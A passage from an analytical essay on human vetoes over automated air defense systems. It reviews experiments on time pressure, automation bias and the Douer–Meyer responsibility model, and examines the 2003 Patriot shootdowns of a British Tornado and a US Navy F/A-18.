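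An anesthetist dealing with a failed airway has somewhat longer. The anesthetist has given drugs that stop the patient's breathing and then can't get a tube into the windpipe or push oxygen in with a mask. A healthy adult who breathed pure oxygen beforehand may have several minutes before blood oxygen falls dangerously low, while a very ill or obese patient may have much less. The anesthetist works through a planned series of alternatives, ending with a cut through the front of the neck. The hard part is often admitting that the gentler methods have failed. The monitor helps by showing the patient's oxygen level falling while the anesthetist is still trying them.

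### What pilots and doctors have that a veto lacks

Pilots sometimes have as little time to respond as air defense crews. An aircraft captain near V1 has less time than destroyer captains reported having in the Red Sea, and a pilot following a TCAS instruction has about as long as a crew facing the hypersonic missile in the earlier example. Experienced pilots and doctors recognize many emergencies at a glance, but they also work under conditions that make a fast response easier.

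A TCAS command and an engine failure on the runway are both clear signals to act, and the pilot has one response ready for each. Airlines train pilots for such emergencies in simulators, though not always well. Pilots answering the *TCAS RA Survey* had practiced the rarer commands only about 30% of the time, and those whose instructors didn't warn them of a command in advance tended to react better to real ones. Pilots also get feedback quickly. They see whether the aircraft stops on the runway, and airlines can use recorded flight data to show them what went wrong.

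An operator considering a veto gets no signal that this particular track may be misidentified. Crews plan and rehearse their response to a missile, so an operator who vetoes a shot departs from the plan while everyone else is carrying it out. The operator may also get little feedback on whether the veto was right. If nothing hits the ship, the track may have been a friendly aircraft, a false echo or a missile that missed.

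Trusting the machine also has different consequences in aviation and air defense. A pilot who obeys an unnecessary TCAS command usually gains or loses a few hundred feet, so aviation authorities can reasonably tell pilots to obey first and question the command afterward. An air defense crew that obeys a mistaken prompt to fire may kill the people in a friendly aircraft. The operator therefore has to question the system's picture in about the time a pilot is given to obey a command.

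### How people use a machine's advice when time is short

In *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, a study for the US Army, Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985) tested something close to a veto. They recruited 24 volunteers from schools and universities to watch simulated aircraft move down a screen and decide which to shoot. Each aircraft took about a minute to come into range. A new one appeared every 11 seconds under the lighter load, with six on the screen at once, and every 4 seconds under the heavier load, with fifteen on the screen.

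The computer judged each aircraft by four clues, such as whether it was in a safe corridor, and each clue was correct 60% of the time. The volunteers could also use a fifth clue, whether the aircraft was on the left or right side of the screen, which was correct 76% of the time. They knew where the friendly and hostile bases were, but had to learn from experience how useful the aircraft's position was. In about a third of cases, the computer's four clues were evenly split. The volunteers' score was the percentage of these cases in which they followed the fifth clue, so guessing would give 50%.

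| Who identified the aircraft | New aircraft every 11 s | New aircraft every 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| The person identified all of them | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| The computer decided and the person could reverse it | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| The computer decided clear cases and asked about the rest | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| The computer alone | 50% | 50% |

When the volunteers could reverse the computer's decision, a form of on-the-loop control, their score fell by about 7 points under the heavier load. Because the fifth clue was wrong 24% of the time, the drop means that correct identifications in these cases fell from about 61% to 58%. The researchers acknowledged that the drop might not hold up under a stricter statistical test.

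This experiment gives some support to the veto. Even with a new aircraft every 4 seconds, people who had information the computer lacked improved on its decisions. But in these cases the computer's decisions were only guesses, so there were many mistakes to catch. A real system makes fewer mistakes, which gives an operator less practice at spotting them. The volunteers were also in no danger, and they earned 6 cents for each aircraft they classified correctly. The Army's operators seemed less inclined to intervene. Chinnis and colleagues wrote that a Patriot officer could override the computer's identifications "but is not likely to do so in most cases".

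The heavier load reduced the score even when there was no computer decision to accept, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust a machine more when they are hurried. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested this more directly in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants, who knew the simulated facial recognition system was right 92.3% of the time, gave an answer, saw the system's answer, and could then change their own.

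After seeing the faces for 2 seconds, people changed their answers in 17.7% of cases, compared with 14.8% after 10 seconds. The system's help raised their accuracy to between 78% and 80%, but they would have scored 92.3% by always agreeing with it. They rejected some of its correct answers and accepted some of its mistakes, so having a person make the final decision lowered accuracy.

When the system was wrong, its advice lowered people's accuracy by 44% after a 2-second view and by 31% after a 10-second one. That difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment doesn't show whether hurried people accept more of its errors. Hua and colleagues also found no significant effect of time pressure in an earlier version, which used different faces that participants found easier to match.

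Studies of other tasks give mixed results. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment in pathology, reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement with the AI. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no such increase, but its participants had good reason not to rely on the aid, which was right only 85% of the time and made people less accurate than those working without it. Earlier experiments that found an increase used much stronger time pressure. On this evidence, hurried people probably rely somewhat more on a machine they know to be good, but none of these experiments tested trained air defense crews under attack.

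Cowen and Williams want designers to counter this reliance by requiring the operator's consent, which keeps the person involved in the decision, rather than expecting the operator to step in when something goes wrong. They make an exception for cases with almost no time left. The Army experiment suggests a compromise in which the computer handles the clear cases and refers the doubtful ones to the operator. Volunteers working this way scored almost as well under the heavier load as under the lighter one.

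But the computer asked for help only when its own clues were evenly split. For about one aircraft in five, at least three of its clues would agree, but the fifth clue would point the other way and be the better guide. The computer labeled those aircraft without asking. The volunteers could still reverse the label, but the main comparison counted only the evenly split cases, so it doesn't show how often they caught mistakes the computer had not flagged as doubtful.

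## How much a veto changes the outcome

A veto changes the outcome only when the operator disagrees with the system, and it helps only when the operator is right. So an operator who almost never disagrees has little effect on what gets shot down, and frequent vetoes may do more harm than good.

### The operator's share of the outcome

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much of an outcome comes from the person and how much from the machine. Its main example is a weapon that finds, classifies and engages targets with a person in or on the loop.

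The weapon in the example encounters both targets and things that look like targets but that it shouldn't shoot. The machine observes one property of each object, such as its radar echo, and the person observes another, such as its appearance. Both make mistakes because some harmless objects give the same readings as targets.

Two numbers describe each observer. The first is sensitivity, written d′, which is the distance between the average reading from a target and the average reading from a harmless object, measured in standard deviations. The second is bias, which is the threshold of evidence the observer needs before answering "target". An observer who fears missing a missile more than killing a friend will set a low threshold. An observer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. With a threshold that favors neither answer, a d′ of 1 means being right 69% of the time, and a d′ of 2.3 means being right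 87% of the time.

The machine classifies the object first. The person combines that classification with their own observation and makes the final decision. The human share of the outcome is then

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

- Z is the outcome, meaning whether the weapon engages the object or not.
- Y is the machine's classification.
- H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who doesn't know what the machine decided.
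- H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does know.

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that happens 98% of the time has 0.14 bits. The human share is 0 if the machine's classification always determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the classification doesn't help an outsider predict the outcome. In the general version of the formula, Y also includes all the machine's measurements and intermediate conclusions.

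Suppose an air defense system chooses to fire at half of all tracks, and the operator stops 2% of those engagements and never fires at anything else. The outcome is certain when the system holds its fire, but 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain when it chooses to fire, which averages 0.07 bits over all tracks. Because the defense engages 49% of tracks, the total uncertainty about whether it will engage a given track is almost exactly 1 bit. The operator therefore accounts for about 7% of the total uncertainty, or about 24% if they stop 10% of engagements.

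Douer and Meyer calculate the share for a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is. It drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and almost to zero at three times. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40% to 60% if both are good and 60% to 80% if both are poor. The share also rises if the person and the machine's designers weigh the possible errors very differently. With thresholds more than ten times apart, a person working with a machine three times as sensitive should still have a share of 40% to 50%.

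In this model, the outcome is the same whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop. But the model ignores time, and the two arrangements differ most when time runs out before the operator decides.

### A large share can be a bad sign

The formula measures an operator's influence, not skill. An operator who stopped 2% of engagements at random would also have a share of 7%, and one who decided every engagement by coin toss would have a share of 62%. An operator who checked every track carefully and correctly found nothing wrong would have a share of zero.

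The share also depends on which tracks are included in the calculation. If the system chooses to fire at 95% of tracks instead of half, the same 2% veto rate gives the operator a share of 37%. If the calculation leaves out every track the system chose not to fire at, the share is 100%, because the system's choice is always to fire and only the operator's decision varies. A figure for human influence over a weapon therefore means little without a description of the tracks used to calculate it.

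Whether a veto does any good depends on how many of the system's choices are mistakes. Suppose 2% of the tracks it chooses to engage are friendly. Out of 1,000 engagements, 20 are against friends and 980 against real threats. A hurried check that is right 70% of the time will correctly mark 14 of the 20 friends as friendly, but it will also wrongly mark 294 of the 980 threats as friendly. An operator who vetoes every engagement marked friendly therefore stops 21 shots at real threats for each friend spared.

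The next table repeats the calculation for better checks. The last column gives the operator's share, calculated with Douer and Meyer's formula, again assuming that the system chooses to fire at half of all tracks.

| How often the check is right | Friends spared, out of 20 | Shots at real threats stopped, out of 980 | Threats per friend spared | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 294 | 21 | 48% |
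| 80% | 16 | 196 | 12 | 39% |
| 90% | 18 | 98 | 5.4 | 26% |
| 95% | 19 | 49 | 2.6 | 18% |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7% |

The perfect operator has the least influence on the outcome, because the system makes few mistakes and this operator corrects only those. The hurried operator has almost seven times as much influence, mostly from vetoes that stop the defense from working.

A hurried operator with the same sensitivity could set a stricter threshold and stop a shot only when the track looks very friendly. If that operator mistook only 1% of threats for friends, the vetoes would stop about 10 shots at real threats and spare 2 friends, or about 5 stopped shots at threats for each friend spared. The other 18 friends would still be fired on.

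These figures assume that the check works equally well on friends and threats, which is optimistic. The system has already mistaken the 20 friends for threats, and an operator looking at the same data will probably do the same. Suppose the operator recognizes only 30% of them and still mistakes 30% of threats for friends. The check is then no better than stopping shots at random, which blocks 49 shots at threats for every shot at a friend. Douer and Meyer's example avoids this problem because the person and the machine observe unrelated properties. A radio call or a flight schedule gives an operator such separate evidence.

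### When to stop a shot

Stopping 21 shots at real threats to save one friend might be a terrible bargain or an acceptable one, depending on the costs. Let p be the probability that the track is friendly, given everything the operator knows. Let C_friend be the cost of shooting a friend, and C_threat the cost of stopping a shot at a real threat. Firing has an expected cost of p × C_friend, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_threat. Stopping is the better choice when

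p × C_friend > (1 − p) × C_threat

which is the same as

p > C_threat / (C_friend + C_threat)

If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as stopping a shot at a threat, the operator should veto whenever the chance that the track is friendly is above 1/11, or about 9%. When the 70% check marks a track as friendly, that chance is 14 in 308, or 4.5%, so the operator should let the system fire. When the 95% check marks a track as friendly, the chance is 19 in 68, or 28%, so the operator should veto.

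Douer and Meyer use the same reasoning to find the best threshold. They adjust the odds that an object is harmless for what the machine has reported, then multiply those odds by the ratio of the two costs. In the example here, once the system has chosen to engage, the odds are 49 to 1 that the track is a threat. A "looks friendly" result from the 70% check lowers those odds only to 21 to 1, while the same result from the 95% check lowers them to 2.6 to 1.

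The poorer, 70% check is therefore worth making only if shooting a friend is between 21 and 114 times as bad as stopping a shot at a threat. Below 21, the operator should let the system fire even when the result is "friendly". Above 114, the operator should stop the shot even when the result is "hostile", because 6 of the 692 tracks that look hostile are friends. For the 95% check, the range is 2.6 to 931. If shooting a friend is more than 49 times as bad, the system shouldn't fire by default, because an unchecked engagement does more harm than good on average.

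Vetoing a shot at a real missile doesn't always result in a hit. If the ship has time for another interceptor, or still has its Phalanx gun, it might destroy nine out of ten of the missiles left by mistaken vetoes. The 21 mistaken vetoes would then lead to about two hits, but they could lead to 21 if the ship had no other defense left. A mistaken veto therefore does less harm when it comes early, although the operator has had less time to look at the track. The harm from shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft also varies, since a fighter jet carries one or two people and an airliner may carry hundreds.

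An operator can follow this rule and still get a bad result. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, give an example in which a machine raises an alarm that, taken alone, would be right 72% of the time. The person's own observation is strong evidence against a problem, and combining it with the alarm lowers the chance of a real one to about 8%. The person ignores the alarm, but the alarm was right. Douer and Meyer rate the decision as entirely reasonable because the chance of a problem was so low, even though they treat a missed problem as twice as bad as a false alarm.

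### How people share a decision with a machine

People don't calculate entropies when they make decisions, so Douer and Meyer also ran experiments. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compared the best possible share of responsibility with the share people actually took and the share they felt they had. The participants were students at Tel Aviv University, 60 in the first experiment and 30 in the second, most of them engineers.

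The students played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller than good ones. A red or green square showed a machine's classification of the item. The student then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether that was correct. Each student judged 100 items with each of two machines, and 40% of the items were defective.

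In the first experiment, the rectangles were easy to judge for half of the students (a d′ of 2.3) and hard for the other half (a d′ of 1). Every student worked with two machines, one with a d′ of 2.3 and one with a d′ of 1.

| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Best share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

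Three of the four groups came fairly close to the ideal share. The weak judges with a good machine should have followed it nearly all the time, but they took almost four times the ideal share. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the machine's help, while the machine alone had a sensitivity of 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy its answer. The second experiment repeated this condition with new students and found nearly the same share, 43%.

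Much like the operator with the 70% check, these students had some evidence of their own, but it was worse than the machine's. They gave it too much weight, even though they got feedback after every item.

The second experiment also included an equally sensitive machine with a very low threshold. It flagged 80% of all items as defective, but only half of those were. The students' share with this machine was 85%, not far above the best share of 73%. When a machine flags almost anything, even a weak judge has good reason to overrule it often. An operator would have a similar reason to overrule an air defense system set to fire at anything doubtful.

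After using each machine, the students rated how much they had contributed. The six groups' average ratings closely followed their actual shares, with a correlation of 0.94 out of a possible 1. But the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on what they had done with it. An operator who thinks the system is excellent may therefore feel uninvolved in its decisions, even after influencing some of them.

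### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, means rejecting output that is right. Automation bias leads an operator with a veto to allow a shot at friendly forces, while algorithm aversion leads the operator to block a shot at a real missile. Both have contributed to disasters. Patriot crews believed false identifications in 2003, and the crew of the USS Vincennes disbelieved correct data about an airliner in 1988.

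In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both errors among future army officers. In 2025 they gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, the comparison group included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

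Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Most then received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random. The researchers measured the two errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see for themselves whether the suggestion was correct.

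The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages appear to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. For trials where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested, while the matched public group hardly reacted.

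Training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing. The statistical adjustment allows for this, but someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to disagree with the AI.

The results for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. According to the paper, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, so whatever protected the cadets from automation bias didn't reduce aversion. Those figures are probably much too high. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 out of 516 trials, and the advice was correct in only about half of those, so the cadets would have had to reject almost nine out of ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes many trials in which a cadet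 had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

People defer much more when they are unsure what they saw. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then showed one image again without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, then heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to launch a simulated missile. They didn't know that the robot's opinions were random.

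When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. In those trials, their accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. People who changed their answers had been less confident from the start. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the thought of killing civilians may have made them more careful.

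The students in Tel Aviv trusted their own judgment too much, while the participants in Holbrook's robot experiments trusted theirs too little. One likely reason is that the students could still see the rectangle while they decided and learned after every item how they were doing, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and never found out whether they or the robot had been right. An operator with a clear radio report may behave more like the students, and one with a vague feeling that something is wrong may give in to the system, as Holbrook's participants did.

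### From the laboratory to a ship under attack

Nobody in these experiments was in danger. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task wasn't particularly stressful and doesn't resemble how militaries identify targets. The cadets took part for a few bonus points in an international relations course. The results show that people make both errors and that circumstances can change how often, but a navy can't use the percentages to predict how often its own crews will fail.

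Expertise probably makes automation bias less common. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts worked on tasks like those in their jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong effect had used paid online workers with no stake in the result. But expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's help. They gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it made the errors larger. The more experienced experts relied less on the AI.

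Another difference suggests that automation bias could be worse on a real watch. The AI advice in the West Point experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas a working air defense system is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with machines that were consistently accurate.

The West Point participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, and could go wrong only by changing it. In automatic mode, an operator may never have formed a separate opinion, and a mistaken shot goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Kahn and colleagues didn't test that kind of error.

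Combat stress could push an operator either way. An operator who believes a missile is about to hit the ship has a strong reason to let the system fire, while one who knows that a friend's aircraft is returning to the carrier may hesitate over every track that could be it. The students in Tel Aviv knew exactly how to weigh their mistakes, because they lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a good one. A crew under attack has to weigh its own lives against those of people it may not know are in the sky.

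## When the system was wrong and the crew could have stopped it: Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In each case the system had reported an enemy missile that didn't exist, and soldiers had some chance to stop the shot. The screen showed the missile coming toward their own position, which put them under a pressure that the laboratory experiments lacked.

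### A mode borrowed from nuclear defense

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the designers had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army operated briefly in the 1970s. This account rests on one conversation, but if true, it would explain a good deal about how the mode works.

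Safeguard's crew gave permission to begin, and the computer then ran the battle. That made sense for a system designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Almost nothing friendly flies there, and wasting an interceptor matters little compared with letting a nuclear warhead through, so an operator would rarely have had reason to veto.

Patriot's targets fly lower, in the same airspace as airliners and friendly jets. Hawley calls its engagement logic "brittle" there, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The automatic mode also gave operators few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for the stages at which they could influence what the system did next, so they could do little except let it run or stop it.

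Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be Patriot's normal setting. Hawley's early studies supported the case against using it on aircraft, and when the Army fielded the system in January 1984, it instructed crews to leave the mode off. The mode stayed in the software because the logic already existed and might be useful in a Cold War emergency. From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 crews switched the mode on against Iraqi Scuds. Stories of near misses with friendly aircraft came out of that war. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automation in air defense, but he couldn't persuade the Army to be more cautious.

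In 2003 Patriot operated in conditions almost opposite to Safeguard's, with far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The radars of the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even an error rate of one in a million could produce a few mistaken shots. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

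### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The pilot was following the published speeds and heights for the return and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a British board of inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses.

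The jet appeared on the Patriot crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched. The missile hit the jet at just under 18,000 feet and killed both airmen instantly.

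A minute is at least four times as long as the destroyer captains in the Red Sea reported having. That is enough time to read a track's data and call another unit, but nearly all the information available to this crew supported the computer's conclusion. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's transponder was not. Its power supply had most likely failed, which might not have shown in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

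The crew also had little outside help because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The board describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was largely cut off from headquarters, not that its computer fired without people. The board believed that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize the jet as friendly even without an IFF reply.

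According to the Ministry of Defence, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, so the crew only had to wait. They did not need to work out that the track was a Tornado. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. Waiting also meant letting an apparent missile keep flying toward the radar. In an account cited by Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire.

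The sources leave some doubt about whether the crew or the machine fired. In the British account, the crew launched the missile. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating procedure during the war as "largely automatic", and Hawley treats both shootdowns as failures of automatic operation. Hesitation by the crew would have held the missile back only in semi-automatic mode, so the British board's view that a delay would probably have saved the jet fits that mode better, though it doesn't prove that the crew was using it.

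The two governments also explained the accident differently. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributing factors because they didn't do enough to prevent fire on friendly aircraft. It also faulted the planning of the jet's route, which didn't account for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

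### Launchers on standby

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They told batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In effect, this put a person back in the loop, but the launcher setting was a poor way to approve a shot. It applied to the launcher, not to a particular track, so an officer who changed it was approving whatever target the computer had already chosen. It also removed the usual difference between preparing to shoot and shooting, because a ready launcher would fire if the system was in automatic mode and had selected a target.

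Patriot crews already had reasons to doubt what their screens showed. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what a Texas television crew saw while embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. Friendly aircraft sometimes appeared on the screens as ballistic missiles, and more often the screens showed missiles where there was nothing. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the command post shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

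A battery in Jordan had also picked up false missile tracks before the war. The Army later acknowledged in an internal report that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's training system couldn't reproduce the false tracks, so soldiers had to learn to recognize them during real watches.

Pilots had begun to worry about Patriot too. According to Bode and Watts, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 on March 25, and the pilot attacked the battery. The Defense Science Board reports that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile site. No one was hurt. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot on the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

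### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on April 2, White was one of two F/A-18 pilots returning to the carrier from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. One Patriot battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the jet, also identified it as a missile, and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops the battery was defending.

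According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, the screen at this second battery, Echo, showed a highly credible ballistic missile track, unlike the false ones its soldiers had seen before. Several batteries appeared to be tracking the same missile, and the system had calculated that it came from Iraq and would hit Echo's own position. Intelligence officers had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads in this area.

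The tactical director, the officer who ran the air battle from the battalion's command center, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, this officer only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the tactical director either didn't know that or forgot it in the rush. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired two missiles, killing White.

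Riggs's sources similarly describe an order that "cocked the gun" and set off an automated launch. In Central Command's account, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Both descriptions could come from the same recorded order, since an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire. But they describe different human failures. An officer who ordered a launch had already judged the track to be hostile, whereas in Hawley's account the system fired before the officer had made the final decision.

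Soldiers could quickly check a track by pressing a tab on the console to call up more data, including whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs reports that the missiles were leaving before anyone could look. The tactical director could also have had the batteries switch out of automatic mode before readying the launchers, but would have had to remember which mode they were in. Riggs's sources say seconds remained before the predicted impact.

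That same night, about 100 miles to the south, Alpha battery of the same battalion nearly shot down the other F/A-18 after the same kind of false identification. Its screen had shown the jet first as unknown and then as a ballistic missile. The soldiers had orders to launch, but their officers waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. Alpha was farther from the front and had more time, and nothing fired before the crew finished checking.

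### A mistaken aircraft or a missile that wasn't there

The sources disagree about what the track was. According to Central Command, operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference between radars created a false track, with no real object behind it. In his account, a PAC-3, one of Patriot's newer interceptors, flew toward the false missile, switched on its own small radar to find it, and hit the nearby F/A-18 instead.

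If the track was White's jet, its speed could have shown the crew that it wasn't a missile. But if Hawley is right, the system was tracking something that didn't exist, and the speed on the screen might have looked entirely convincing. The crew would then have had to doubt that anything was there, and identifying nearby friendly jets would not have been enough.

The physicist Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, explains how interference could produce such ghosts. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to come back. If it receives an echo of a pulse from a neighboring battery's radar, it starts the clock at the wrong moment and puts the object at the wrong distance. The error is

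(c × Δt + ΔR) / 2

- c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second.
- Δt is how much later the neighboring radar sent its pulse than the receiving one.
- ΔR is how much farther the aircraft is from the neighboring radar than from the receiving one.

If the pulses are a ten-thousandth of a second apart and the aircraft is 10 kilometers farther from the neighboring battery than from the receiving radar, that radar places a ghost 20 kilometers beyond the real aircraft. If the gap between the pulses changes by a hundred-thousandth of a second every second, the ghost's apparent speed toward or away from the radar also differs from the aircraft's by 1.5 kilometers per second, which is enough to make it look like a ballistic missile.

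According to MIT Technology Review, Postol also argues that the system matches these ghosts with real aircraft nearby, and the crew mistakes an aircraft for a missile. This could reconcile Hawley's version with Central Command's, but it remains a hypothesis. The evidence that might have tested it is missing because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

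If Postol's explanation is right, the agreement between the batteries was also much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. Central Command found that their matching reports had made operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile for one aircraft in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in ten thousand, but if the radars are interfering with each other, both may be wrong nearly as often as one. An operator who asked a second battery for confirmation could then have received the same false report.

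### Who should have stopped it

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director. The board believed there was enough evidence after the launch to end the engagement while the missiles were still in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted and called it an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a mistake as avoidable once its result is known. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and Hawley doubted that they knew for certain they were firing at an F/A-18.

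Alpha's case gives the board's view some support, because its officers delayed despite an order and found reason to hold fire. Patriot crews can also abort a missile after launch, so the tactical director technically had a veto. But Alpha's officers examined the track before launching anything. The tactical director would first have had to realize that an order meant as preparation had launched two missiles, then doubt a track that two batteries and the command center had accepted, and then order the abort.

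The time left depends on the distance to the jet. At 20 kilometers, the missiles may have taken about 20 seconds to reach it. That is enough to read a track's speed, but less than the 35 seconds investigators allowed for the Hudson River pilots' decision. The board's finding is persuasive only if the tactical director already had a reason to doubt the track and was free to look for one.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode eleven years earlier and so had a stake in blaming how the Army used the system. Still, what Echo's soldiers did the day after the shootdown supports Hawley's argument. Their screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. They had lost contact with the command center and had authority to fire, but their commanders no longer trusted the system and held back. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The soldiers had the same equipment as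 the day before and no time to retrain, but they had learned that a convincing missile on the screen could be a friendly jet.

According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but its public summary didn't explain how. Still, Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

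*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, includes the Patriot shootdowns among its four cases. It argues that accidents can begin decades before a battle, when contractors design the software with little input from the soldiers who will use it. If the engineer's story is right, the Safeguard logic that survived in Patriot is a good example. Even with such an early cause, the Army had later chances to prevent the shootdowns. It could have shared the reports from Jordan, and commanders could have taken the batteries out of automatic mode when they put the launchers on standby.

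### The Air Force takes over the decision

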